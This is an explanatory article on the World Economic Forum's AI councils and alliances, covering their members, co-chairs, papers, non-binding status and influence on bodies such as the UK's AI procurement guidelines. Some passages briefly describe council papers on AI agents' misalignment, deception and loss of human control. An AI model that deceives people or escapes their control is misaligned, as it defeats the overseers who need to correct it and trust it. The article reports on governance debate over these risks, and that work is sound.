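# The World Economic Forum's AI councils: membership, influence and criticism

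## What the councils are and who sits on them

The World Economic Forum, a foundation near Geneva best known for its annual meeting in Davos, has convened councils of invited experts on artificial intelligence (AI) since the mid-2010s. The councils discuss AI, write papers and give nonbinding advice. Their names, hosts and members have changed several times. The Forum has also run other AI bodies, some far larger, and press reports and the Forum's own pages use similar names for all of them.

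The Forum dates from 1971. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum*, a profile written in the Forum's voice, describes it as a not-for-profit foundation whose members are large corporations. Its main income is membership and partnership fees from companies. Unlike the UN and other intergovernmental bodies, it has no member states and gives states no vote. It follows the multistakeholder model, in which companies, governments, academics and civil society deliberate together instead of governments deciding among themselves. Companies therefore both fund the Forum and take part in its discussions. In a press release from Davos, the World Economic Forum (2019) called itself "the International Organization for Public-Private Cooperation" and described businesses and start-ups as "crucial parts" of its multistakeholder approach.

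### The succession of AI bodies

The earliest of the councils was the Global Agenda Council on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. The World Economic Forum's biography of Luke Muehlhauser lists him as a member while he was head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. Muehlhauser left that post in 2015, so the council existed by then. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell was vice-chair of the Forum's council on AI and robotics, according to a speaker's biography in World Summit AI's *10 years of WSAI*. The Forum replaced its Global Agenda Councils with Global Future Councils in 2016, and Russell's biography is undated, so it could refer to either kind. Two names are too few to establish how many members there were. Both men were publicly arguing at the time that advanced AI might escape human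 control.

The Global AI Council of 2019 came from another part of the Forum, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (the Centre), which had run technology policy pilots with governments since 2017 from its headquarters in San Francisco. By January 2019, according to the World Economic Forum, the Centre's network included more than 80 companies and over 20 governmental partners, among them the United Kingdom, Japan, India, China and Rwanda. That month, at Davos, the Forum presented an AI council with the investor Kai-Fu Lee as a leading member. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the formal launch on 29 May 2019, when the Centre set up six councils with more than 200 members in total. Their subjects included AI, self-driving cars, precision medicine and blockchain, and all six met that day in San Francisco. The councils were to give policy guidance and find gaps in governance.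 Unlike the Global Future Councils, the Global AI Council was tied to the Centre's pilots through this work.

Two alliances followed, though neither is a council. The Global AI Action Alliance launched in January 2021 with more than 100 partner organisations. Devex's *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation* named its co-chairs as Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, and Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that funds AI and data projects. ETCentric's *World Economic Forum Introduces Global AI Action Alliance* (2021) listed the steering committee's members as including Sharan Burrow, general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation, the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) and UNESCO. The same report put the McGovern Foundation's contribution at $500,000.

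In June 2023 the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance, now its largest AI body. The Alliance's first briefing papers, the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (January 2024), list over 250 members from more than 200 organisations. Digital Watch later gave over 600 members from more than 460 organisations. The Forum's newer pages give different figures: *About the AI Global Alliance* lists 603 members from more than 500 organisations, while the Alliance's front page, *AI Global Alliance*, lists over 1,200 individual members and over 600 organisations. The Forum probably updated only one of the two pages. On any of these figures the Alliance is at least ten times the size of a council. Organisations can also ask to join it, according to the front page, whereas a council seat goes to a named person. IBM and the consultancy Accenture lead the Alliance with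 the Forum as "knowledge partners", according to the Technical University of Munich's notice *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*.

The AI Global Alliance is the AI Governance Alliance under a new name. The old web address now opens a page with the new title. On its timeline, the Forum dates the launch of the "AI Global Alliance" to June 2023, when that name did not yet exist. Two versions of the Forum's biography of Cathy Li, who heads its AI work, are almost identical, except that she oversees the "AI Governance Alliance (AIGA)" in the earlier one and the "AI Global Alliance (AIGA)" in the later one. None of these pages dates the change. The new name drops the word "governance", and the workstreams now listed on the front page focus heavily on the adoption of AI by industry, national competitiveness and "AI-first enterprises", with one track on governance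 and regulation.

The Global Future Council on the Future of AI sat in 2023–2024 to consider the opportunities and risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In October 2024 it produced a white paper on how to make AI systems respect human values. For 2025–2026 the Forum replaced it with a Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence (the AGI council). The Forum describes artificial general intelligence as machines with human-like cognitive abilities that can teach themselves. In *2025-2026 Term of Global Future Councils*, a set of preliminary descriptions, it asked the new council to explore "the path to AGI and the critical role of open source" in dealing with the consequences. Other councils of the same term also touch on AI, including one on autonomous systems, which covers robots, and one on jobs and frontier technologies.

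The AGI council and the Alliance are easy to confuse because both now belong to the Forum's Centre for AI Excellence, but they publish separately. The Alliance, which has 600 member organisations, produced the reports on business adoption and AI infrastructure, and the AGI council produced the papers on loss of control.

### How a council works

A Global Future Council has about 20 members and two co-chairs, whom the Forum picks as eminent figures in the field. A Forum employee, the council manager, runs its operations and manages the papers and other output due by the end of the term. These rules come from *The Network of Global Future Councils*, the Forum's concept note for 2025–2026, when the network had 35 councils and around 700 members. Members take part as individuals in online meetings and through TopLink, the Forum's internal platform. Once a year all the councils gather for two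 days in the United Arab Emirates, whose government prepares the event with the Forum. The gathering falls in October or November so that councils can finish drafts there and feed them into the Davos meeting in January.

Council members have other jobs, while the manager, who schedules the meetings and sees the paper through to publication, works for the Forum. Managers can also stay longer than the members. Benjamin Larsen was one of three managers of the 2023–2024 council and then the first manager that the Forum named for the AGI council. Audrey Duet now holds that post. No public account shows how much managers shape the text of a paper, and the job could be largely clerical.

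Membership is by invitation only. Neither the concept note nor the network's public page, the World Economic Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils*, states who decides on the invitations or sets out selection criteria or quotas for the different sectors. The closest the concept note comes to a criterion is its claim that the term brings together "the most relevant and knowledgeable thought leaders". An outsider cannot tell from this why one professor received a seat and another did not, or whether a company's standing as a paying partner affects selection. Critics of the Forum have put much emphasis on selection by invitation.

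Previous work with the Forum looks like one route to a seat, though it is impossible to say how common a route it is. Best Practice AI (2019), a London consultancy, announced that its co-founder Simon Greenman had accepted a seat on the Global AI Council, and said the invitation followed the firm's work on a Forum toolkit for company boards. The same release announced that the firm had joined the Centre's AI programme. This is a single case, and the Centre's council may have invited members differently from the Global Future Councils. But the 2023–2024 council also had members with earlier ties to the Forum. Vilas Dhar had co-chaired the Action Alliance of 2021, and Kay Firth-Butterfield, who sat as a research fellow of the University of Texas at Austin, had been a director at the Centre in 2019.

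The network's page lists 2025–2026 as the current term, which ends in December 2026. The Forum appears to have announced nothing yet about an AI council for 2027, but that may mean little, since it launched the current term only in March 2025.

### Who the members are

The 2023–2024 council is the only one with a membership list good enough to count from. The council's paper, the World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024), lists fifteen people at the back, one co-chair and fourteen members. They are grouped below by the post that the Forum prints beside each name.

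| Sector | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 6 | Virginia Dignum (Umeå University, co-chair), Kay Firth-Butterfield (University of Texas at Austin), Pascale Fung (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology), Mohan Kankanhalli (National University of Singapore), Edson Prestes (Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul), Adrian Weller (University of Cambridge) |
| Companies | 5 | Fatmah Baothman (Abdullah Alothain AI and R&D), Karim Beguir (InstaDeep), Alice Friend (Google), Sara Hooker (Cohere for AI), Francesca Rossi (IBM) |
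| Civil society | 3 | Vilas Dhar (Patrick J. McGovern Foundation), Jibu Elias (Mozilla Foundation), Constanza Gomez-Mont (C Minds) |
| Government | 1 | Saqr Binghalib (Prime Minister's Office, United Arab Emirates) |
| International organisations | 0 | |

Companies held a third of the places, fewer than the universities. The public sector was thinly represented. The Forum describes the network as bringing together academia, business, government, civil society and international organisations, but this council had nobody from international organisations and only one government official, from Switzerland, which hosts the Forum's annual meeting. Some of the classifications are debatable. Hooker is counted under companies but could go under civil society, because Cohere for AI was the non-profit research arm of a Canadian AI company. Companies and civil society would then have four members each.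 Firth-Butterfield is counted as an academic, although she spent years at the Centre. The list may also be incomplete, since it has fewer than the usual 20 members and Dignum is the only co-chair on it.

Five of the fifteen had employers or posts based in North America, three in Europe, three in South and East Asia, two in Latin America and two in the Gulf. None were based in mainland China or Africa, although Beguir's company started in Tunis before moving its headquarters to London.

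The only known members of the Global AI Council are those named in the press. The Forum promised a full list of the six councils' members for July 2019. In May it gave VentureBeat a few names, which included the two co-chairs, the companies IBM and Element AI, the engineers' association IEEE, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks), and ministers from the United Kingdom, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates. Sinovation Ventures, Lee's investment firm, had earlier listed the heads of Tencent and Salesforce and the technology chief of Accenture as members of the council announced at Davos, though the Salesforce member, Alex Dayon, was its president. If all three stayed on, the council had thirteen known members, including Greenman. Eight came from companies, three from governments, two from non-profit bodies and none from universities. Press notices tend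 to favour famous names and firms advertising their own seats, so the full council may well have been more mixed.

The AGI council's members cannot be counted in the same way because its page, the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence*, lists the two co-chairs and the manager but no ordinary members.

### The co-chairs

In 2019 the co-chairs of the Global AI Council were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who ran a venture capital firm that invested in Chinese technology companies. The pairing may have been partly diplomatic, since Smith and Lee represented the two leading AI industries. ETCentric's *World Economic Forum Launches Councils on AI, IoT, More* reported at the time that the council was supposed to find common ground on AI between the United States, China and the rest of the world.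 Both men also had a direct commercial interest in the policies on which their council was to advise.

The AGI council's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Akiko Murakami, neither of whom the Forum lists under a company. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He is one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe from advanced AI, and he also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Murakami is executive director of Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body that works on how to evaluate the safety of AI systems.

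The contrast between the co-chairs in 2019, Smith and Lee, and those in 2025, Bengio and Murakami, seems to reflect the kind of body each pair led at least as much as any shift at the Forum from industry to safety. Academics and people worried about AI risk were prominent in the Forum's expert network from early on, with Russell and Muehlhauser in the 2010s and Dignum in 2023. Business leaders have been most visible in the bodies closer to policy pilots and corporate adoption: Smith and Lee at the Centre's council, Krishna at the Action Alliance, and IBM and Accenture at the Alliance. IBM has been represented in both groups, since Rossi sat on the 2023–2024 council. The Alliance, with its corporate partners, continues alongside Bengio and Murakami's council.

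## What the councils publish and what force it has

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the AGI council published five papers on how governments and companies should prepare for artificial general intelligence. The papers are at most soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and recommendations that are not legally binding but may shape later rules or practice.

### From brief to publication

The World Economic Forum decides what question each council will work on. Its preliminary descriptions of the 2025–2026 councils set out a problem in a few lines and a question for each council to answer. They included the name of the employee who would manage each council, but no co-chairs or members. A planned council on "data frontiers" was later replaced by one on data equity, and one on financing for nature and climate was dropped from the list. The AGI council's question is still on the council's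 page with the same wording.

It is less clear who writes the papers. The concept note does not assign the drafting to anyone or provide for outside review. The closest thing to a review stage is the yearly meeting in the United Arab Emirates. The AGI council's first paper appeared around the time of the 2025 meeting. The other four came out between April and July 2026, when no meeting was due, so the council presumably finished them online.

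The Forum publishes the results without vouching for them. Its standard disclaimer, which appears in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), describes the findings as the product of a collaborative process "facilitated and endorsed by the World Economic Forum", but says they do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum, or of all its members and partners. A 2026 report by the Alliance has the same wording, and the council's papers probably do too. The Forum endorses only the process, and council members take part as individuals, so neither the Forum nor the members' employers are committed to any recommendation.

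The Forum lets anyone republish its reports under a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use and altered versions. A ministry could use a council's ideas, which copyright does not protect, but it would need permission to publish an adapted version of a report as its own guidelines.

The World Economic Forum assigns itself the first role in acting on the councils' work. According to the concept note, its own initiatives, communities and meetings take the councils' insights forward "to ensure impact and influence". The papers are also meant for outside audiences, which the Forum describes in broad terms.

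### The AGI council's five papers

The table below follows the summaries that the World Economic Forum gives on the council's page.

| Published | Paper | Main argument | Recommendations and addressees |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | *Preparing for Artificial General Intelligence* | Expected timelines are shifting, while autonomous AI research and competition add to the risks | Governments, industry and researchers should improve transparency, safety and international coordination |
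| April 2026 | *International Collaboration and Strategic Competition* | The stakes of AGI are global, so countries now need to collaborate | A framework for global governance, risk management and coordinated action; no addressee named |
| April 2026 | *Agency, Misalignment and Control* | AI agents are rapidly gaining autonomy, with new risks of misalignment, deception and loss of control | "Practical recommendations" for developers, adopters and policy-makers |
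| May 2026 | *Timelines and Policy Preparedness* | Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive delays action, and governments should prepare instead of trying to predict | Policy-makers should use scenario planning, no-regrets actions and evidence-based governance |
| July 2026 | *Cybersecurity as an early indicator of frontier AI capabilities* | Progress at the frontier may show in cyberattack and defence before it shows in benchmarks | Steps to strengthen global preparedness and governance; no addressee named |

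None of the summaries includes a deadline, a monitor or a named body that has to reply. Summaries leave out detail, but a date or a named institution would be among the most useful details to include. If the recommendations are no more specific than the summaries, nobody could check a year later whether "industry" had followed them.

The May 2026 paper makes the argument that a government could most easily use. Forecasts of AGI differ widely, and a ministry that waits for them to converge may wait too long. The council advises planning for several scenarios and beginning with no-regrets actions, which are worth taking whether AGI comes soon or late. Hiring officials who can test AI models would be an example. This approach removes one excuse for delay, but few people oppose no-regrets actions, almost by definition. A limit on training powerful models would not qualify, because it would be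 expensive if AGI turned out to be far off. The method therefore offers little help with the decisions on which states and companies disagree most.

The July 2026 paper claims that cybersecurity would give an earlier signal than benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for measuring what AI models can do. The claim is plausible, and events could test it. Developers can train models towards benchmarks, and a benchmark stops measuring progress once models solve nearly all of it. Breaking into a well-defended computer system is harder to rehearse, and the attacker can usually tell whether it worked. But attackers and victims both have reasons to keep quiet, so an early-warning system of this kind would depend on companies and states reporting what they find. The council can only recommend such reporting.

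The April paper on agents concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop it. The Forum says the paper aims first to "raise awareness and foster dialogue" and second to make recommendations. People only need to discuss the paper for it to meet the first aim. According to the other April paper, states that coordinate will gain "resilience, competitiveness and broadly shared prosperity". This promise may help persuade finance ministries to support coordination, but competitiveness and coordination conflict when a safety measure slows down a country's own AI companies.

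### The question about open source

The Forum asked the council about the path to AGI and the role of open source. The council has dealt with the first at length, but none of the five papers' titles or summaries mentions the second. A summary of a few sentences could leave out a passage on open source, but would be unlikely to omit a paper's main theme. The council's term is almost over, and its page lists nothing after July.

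The omission matters because open release bears directly on the subjects the council did choose. Once a developer releases a model for download, it cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Openness also lets outside researchers inspect a model and lets poorer countries use one without depending on a few foreign companies. The Forum does not explain the omission. Experts who agree about loss of control may well disagree about open models, and a council that publishes jointly can avoid a split by leaving the subject out. The council may also have found other topics more urgent.

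The council's predecessor also narrowed its brief. The World Economic Forum's page *Global Future Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which appears to describe the 2023–2024 council, includes a broad question about foundation models. That council's white paper, *AI Value Alignment*, covers one part of the question, how to build ethical principles into an AI system at every stage from development to deployment. The paper advises organisations that make or run AI systems. The AGI council has directed its work much more at governments and at the danger that AI systems escape control altogether.

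### The Alliance's reports

The Alliance publishes more than the council does, mostly with consultancies. Its list of publications, the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports*, had 19 entries in November 2026, 13 of which name a consultancy as collaborator. Accenture appears on six, Capgemini on three, Bain & Company on two, and Kearney and KPMG on one each. Another entry, a guide for investors, names the research institute of CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension fund.

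Two of the other five entries, the value alignment paper and a paper on data equity, are each by a Global Future Council rather than the Alliance. Without them, consultancies appear on 13 of 17 entries. The AGI council's five papers are not on the list, and the summaries on the council's page name no company. A partner could still have gone unnamed, since the entry for the Alliance's first briefing papers names none, although IBM and Accenture were knowledge partners of the Alliance as a whole. But the Forum credits a consultancy in each of the first ten entries on the Alliance's list, so it would be odd for it to leave a partner out of all five council summaries.

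The Alliance's two recent reports on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, give an idea of what a partnership involves. The Forum wrote the first, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), "in collaboration with Capgemini", a French consultancy and technology firm. Cathy Li of the Forum and Roshan Gya, then chief executive of the firm's consulting arm, Capgemini Invent, signed the foreword, where they describe the Forum and Capgemini as "advancing this subject" together through the Alliance. Gya's successor, Volker Darius, signed the foreword to the 2026 sequel with Li and the Forum's chief technology officer, according to a copy of the report. The firm therefore shares in the writing, but the Forum does not say on its reports page who pays for the work or which side drafts what.

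Companies also supply much of the material. Kearney's report draws on more than 50 "leading organizations", and one of Accenture's draws on hundreds of applicants to a Forum programme that selects examples of AI adoption. The consultancies earn fees by advising on the adoption that these reports encourage. The World Economic Forum's *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities* describes the Alliance's workstream on frontier AI as bringing together chief science officers, technical leaders and AI developers to build consensus on safe deployment.

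The council and the Alliance have published very different advice on AI agents within months of each other. The council's paper warns of deception and loss of control. The Alliance's 2026 playbook explains how companies can move from trials to large numbers of agents. It introduces an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which an organisation can use to record what an agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) calls these profiles "enforceable", but the word refers to the limits a company places on its own agents, and no company has to adopt the profile.

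A similar pair of publications covers cybersecurity, one from the council and the other from a project separate from both the council and the Alliance. The project published *Empowering Defenders*, a guide to using AI in cyber defence, in May 2026, two months before the council's paper. The guide contains 20 case studies from the Forum's partners, according to the World Economic Forum's *About the "Cyber Frontiers" initiative*. The Forum developed it with KPMG, according to Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum report highlights growing role of AI in cybersecurity operations*. *Empowering Defenders* presents AI as a tool for security teams, whereas the council uses cybersecurity to gauge how far AI has come.

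The business reports have no more legal force than the council's papers, but companies may find them easier to follow. A firm can adopt an authorisation profile by itself, and it has a commercial reason to stop its agents from making expensive mistakes. Much of what the council wants, above all international coordination, works only if governments and rival developers act together.

### Why nothing here binds

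No state created the councils, and none has committed to following their advice. The Forum is a private foundation, so it cannot make law or punish a government or company for ignoring a paper. Under the concept note, the councils do not vote, and nobody has to reply to them. The Forum's publications sometimes use official-sounding language. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on the Future of Complex Risks* (2024), for example, describes another council's task as its "mandate", although that mandate comes from the Forum rather than from any state.

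Other expert groups on AI also lack binding powers, but most have closer ties to governments. States created the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, through a General Assembly resolution. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, informed the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the UN convened all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led. The report's advisory panel includes members from the countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

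The closest comparison to the AGI council is a less official group, a panel of AGI experts convened by a council of former presidents of the General Assembly. In 2025 the panel produced a report on "urgent considerations" for the Assembly, which the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced that May. The Assembly did not have to respond to this report either, but the panel had picked one recipient that could put the matter on its agenda, and an observer can look up whether it did. There is no such place to look for a response to the AGI council's papers. The AGI council's advice gains force only if someone with authority adopts it, for instance by writing it into law or government purchasing rules.

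### Whether soft law of this kind is worth having

Defenders of soft law usually argue that it is quick, that experts can write it without diplomatic bargaining, and that rivals talk more freely when nothing they say commits them. The AGI council has been quick. It published its first paper seven months after its term began and nine months before the UN panel's preliminary report. The comparison is slightly unfair because the panel did not exist when the council started work, but an informal council is faster partly because it can start without waiting for states to agree to create it.

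Bengio, who sits on both kinds of body, provides the best evidence for the second point. Slides the Millennium Project (2026) published in May quote Bengio as regretting that the UN panel has no working group on AGI. One group covers misalignment, but most members worry more about present harms, inequality, human rights and the concerns of poorer countries. Bengio reported "pushback" against more hypothetical risks and expected the panel to mention deception by AI systems, but not loss of control as a plausible consequence. The Forum's council, by contrast, published a paper in April with "control" in its title.

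So an informal council can take up a danger that a more representative body finds too speculative, partly because the Forum chooses who takes part. The UN panel may be reluctant because it is too cautious, or because of what a wider range of experts think of the evidence. Agreement among about 20 invited people cannot show which explanation is right.

The third point, about rivals, has little support in the council's case. The Forum names only the co-chairs, so outsiders cannot tell whether Americans and Chinese discussed these papers at all. The pairing of Brad Smith and Kai-Fu Lee in 2019 fits the argument much better. In 2026, it was the UN that demonstrably invited both governments to its meeting.

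One objection to all this is that a recommendation without follow-up requires nothing of its signatories. The Forum has published a version of this objection itself. An article on its site calls a political declaration on the military use of AI "voluntary, non-binding and ultimately insufficient" (World Economic Forum, 2025). Since 58 states have endorsed that declaration, critics can at least hold them to their word. The council's papers involve even less commitment, because no government or company has put its name to their recommendations.

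A United Nations expert advisory body wrote in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that governments, companies and other organisations had already adopted "hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles". It saw the problems as poor representation, coordination and implementation. The AGI council's papers could help with coordination if governments took them up, but they would not help with implementation unless someone tracked what happened to their recommendations.

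The Forum seems to treat further discussion as the follow-up to its papers. Its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) says that a white paper on the world economy "informed a high-level dialogue" at Davos with more than 60 chief executives and policy-makers. That paper did not come from an AI council, but the AGI council's work is also meant to spread through the Forum's meetings and initiatives. Checking what governments and developers had done about the council's recommendations would take a year or more, but its term ends five months after its latest paper.

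## Evidence of influence on governments and international bodies

Evidence that the Forum influenced public policy varies in strength. Shared members are the weakest evidence, because they show only that ideas could have passed between the Forum and public bodies. A citation shows that officials knew of a Forum paper, but they may have cited it to support a decision they had already made. Joint drafting means that the Forum helped write the text, and official adoption gives the text a government's authority. The strongest evidence is a change in practice, where officials do something they would not otherwise have done, such as buying a system on different terms.

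The best-documented case is a set of British guidelines for buying AI. The Forum helped write them and the government adopted them, but there is little evidence that they changed what officials bought. The Forum's contribution came from the Centre, not from any of the councils.

### Shared members

Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, sat on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which produced *Governing AI for Humanity* in 2024. His biography in the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists him as a member of the Forum's "AI Governance Council", but none of the Forum's AI bodies seems to have had exactly that name. This probably refers to the Alliance, then called the AI Governance Alliance, but it could refer to the Global AI Council, which had a minister from the Emirates. Virginia Dignum and Vilas Dhar, both members of the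 Forum's 2023–2024 council, also sat on the UN body. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs both the AGI council and the UN's scientific panel.

These overlaps do not show which way ideas travelled. Al Olama became AI minister in 2017, and his government prepares the yearly meeting of the Forum's councils. He could have taken the Forum's ideas to the UN, the UN's ideas to the Forum, or his own government's ideas to both. The Forum is less likely to be the source in the case of Dignum and Dhar, because their council published its white paper in October 2024, a month after the UN body's final report. Any influence on the report would have had to come from drafts or conversation.

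The dates are less of an obstacle in Bengio's case, because most of the AGI council's papers came out before the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026. But Bengio had warned about loss of control for years, and led the first International AI Safety Report, which appeared two months before the council's term began. His earlier work could therefore explain any point on which the council and the panel agree. The pushback he met on the UN panel also suggests that even a co-chair of both bodies could not simply get one to take up a subject from the other.

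After the 2019 Global AI Council was set up, the Forum planned to test its advice on buying AI with the United Kingdom, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates, the three governments whose ministers VentureBeat had named as council members. This overlap is not clear evidence that the council influenced those governments, because the United Kingdom had joined the project eight months before the council existed. Its minister's seat on the council may have resulted from that partnership.

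### Citation

The World Economic Forum submitted its advice on buying AI to the US standards agency, NIST, which had asked for comments on a planned framework for managing AI risks. This shows that the Forum sought influence in Washington, but not that it had any. A reference to a Forum paper in a report by the UN's advisory body or scientific panel would be better evidence, since the Forum could not put it there. That evidence would be stronger if a recommendation relied on the paper than if the paper were one of many cited in a footnote.

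The UK Government's *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2023), a policy note for central departments, lists the procurement guidelines among the guidance that buyers should know and describes them as joint guidance from the Cabinet Office, the Office for AI and the Forum. Because the government is citing its own publication, the note is mainly evidence that the guidelines still have official standing.

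### Who wrote the advice on buying AI

On 20 September 2018 the World Economic Forum announced that the United Kingdom would help it develop a policy for government purchases of AI. The United Kingdom was the first country to join and agreed to send an official to the Centre in San Francisco, according to Eurasia Review's *UK Partners With World Economic Forum To Develop First Artificial Intelligence Procurement*. Kay Firth-Butterfield, then the Forum's head of AI, hoped that governments' buying power would lead companies to apply the same standards to products they sold elsewhere.

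The project produced the British guidelines and a closely related international toolkit, the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020). The toolkit lists five lead authors. Sabine Gerdon was on secondment from the Office for AI, the British government's AI policy unit. Eddan Katz led the project for the Forum, and Emilie LeGrand was a student fellow from McGill University. The other two came from companies, Julián Torres Santeli from Deloitte Canada's AI practice and Gordon Morrison from the software firm Splunk, where he was a director of government affairs. A fellow from Salesforce, another software company, also worked with the Forum's staff.

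The Global AI Council had no visible part in this work. VentureBeat's *U.K., Salesforce, and World Economic Forum debut AI procurement guidelines for governments* (2019) credited the Centre and its AI team. It reported that the work had taken about ten months by September 2019, so drafting began around November 2018, half a year before the council launched. The toolkit's acknowledgements list dozens of people and organisations, but not the council or any of the members named in the press. The council may still have commented informally. Two people involved in the project, Firth-Butterfield and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, joined a Forum council on AI years later.

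The companies had a conflict of interest. Deloitte advises governments on AI, and Salesforce and Splunk sell software to them, so their employees helped write advice for their own customers. The toolkit is fairly open about the commercial motive, arguing that sensible rules can overcome governments' reluctance to buy and "actually open new markets for companies". Two of its boxes, one on documentation for AI models and the other on explaining a model's decisions, use Google products as examples, and an inexperienced buyer could easily read these as recommendations. The toolkit also thanks Google Cloud's head of AI policy.

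Under the toolkit, bidders should describe their ethical practices and give examples of past projects, with client references, which clearly favours established suppliers. In *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells objected to the same passage in the 2019 version because new companies would have no such references. He wanted the Forum to remove the passage, but the Forum kept it in 2020. The British guidelines leave it out of their ten main considerations.

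Much of the other advice goes against suppliers' interests. Buyers should avoid depending on one vendor, make the vendor train their staff, ensure that outsiders can audit the system, and ask for royalty-free licences to any vendor-owned technology in it. The conflict of interest seems to have affected the contract terms less than the choice of examples and perhaps the assumption that governments should buy more AI. Company employees were worth consulting because they know where such contracts go wrong, but it would have been safer not to make them lead authors.

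### Official adoption

The Forum published its guidelines in September 2019, and the Office for AI adopted its own draft at the same time. Sanchez-Graells found the two documents substantially the same in content, although the British draft used different language and narrowed some principles to fit British law and policy. The final version, the UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), appeared on 8 June 2020, the same day the Forum announced its toolkit.

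Most of the ten British considerations closely match one of the Forum's ten guidelines, though the order differs. Both versions advise buyers to describe a problem instead of specifying a solution, check that they have usable data before going to market, and assemble a team with a range of skills. The British text also provides much firmer evidence of influence than this resemblance, because it states that the guidelines "were initiated through" the Forum's project and names the Centre as a collaborator alongside three parts of the British government.

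The Forum may not have persuaded Britain of anything new, because the British draft built on the government's existing Data Ethics Framework and its guide to using AI in the public sector. A British official was also one of the toolkit's lead authors, so Britain and the Forum probably influenced each other. The Forum gave the British government an international audience for an approach it already favoured. When the partnership began, the minister Margot James spoke of Britain's history of "shaping the international rules" for new technologies, and in 2020 her successor, Caroline Dinenage, urged public bodies around the world to adopt the guidelines.

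The guidelines are still in place, and in May 2026 they were available on the government's website on a page titled UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2025). They are optional and aimed at central departments, though other public bodies may also follow them. According to the text, they will be updated as the government's use of AI evolves, but they are still dated June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. They deal mostly with machine learning in general.

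No later document appears to have replaced the 2020 guidelines. In February 2025 the UK government launched a broader AI playbook, which the Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) describes as technical guidance on using AI safely and effectively. Two weeks later, the revised policy note on procurement still referred buyers to the 2020 guidelines. A replacement may be coming, since the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025) refers to official plans for a new framework for sourcing and procuring AI.

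The Forum's influence on national AI strategies is harder to establish. The Forum published a framework for writing such strategies in 2019, but Canada, China and France already had theirs by then. Almost every strategy covers skills, data, research and ethics, so a later one could match the framework's outline even if its drafters had never read it. A strategy that credited the Forum with part of the drafting would be much better evidence. Rwanda, India, Colombia and Azerbaijan have all hosted centres affiliated with the Forum, which gave it access to officials there, but such access, like shared membership, is weaker evidence of influence than joint drafting.

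In Brazil, the national strategy seems to have influenced the Forum's project. The strategy recommended that public bodies assess the possible harms of an algorithm before using it. The Forum's Brazilian affiliate then helped São Paulo's metro carry out the country's first such assessment. The World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) presents the assessment as following the recommendation.

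### Changed practice

The guidelines can change practice only if buyers can apply them, and Sanchez-Graells doubted that they could. In a review of the Forum's 2019 text, he called it "an issue-spotting instrument rather than [...] a guidance tool". He thought it was strong on data because buyers had to establish what data they had and who could use it before writing a tender. But he argued that other parts listed problems as if an ordinary public buyer could solve them.

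Sanchez-Graells's legal examples are the most convincing. One guideline was that buyers should find all the relevant laws and refer to them in the call for proposals. Laws apply whether or not a tender mentions them, and no buyer could check every rule that binds every foreign bidder. Another was that buyers should explain how people could contest an automated decision, when lawyers were still arguing over what European data protection law required. The text was also written for readers with a knowledge of data science that most public bodies lacked. He advised other governments to wait before adopting it, especially if adoption would discourage them from writing more practical guidance.

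This review covered an early version, and the British government published a longer text the next year, with sections on each stage of a purchase. Sanchez-Graells remained unconvinced and, in a later post, *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, called the government's policy note "as limited as" the guidelines and said that officials would need considerable expertise to apply it.

The Forum's own account is more favourable. According to the World Economic Forum (2020), the British government used the guidelines in purchases with the business department and the Food Standards Agency, and tested them in workshops with the transport department and a defence laboratory. NHSX, the unit then responsible for digital technology in the health service, also adopted them for AI purchases. The toolkit's acknowledgements name two officials of the Food Standards Agency, so the agency was clearly involved.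 But the Forum does not identify a contract, a rejected bid or a clause that would have been different without the guidelines. Its example from Dubai is no more conclusive. The electricity and water authority there worked with the Forum and its local centre on a proposal for a chatbot to answer executives' questions about data.

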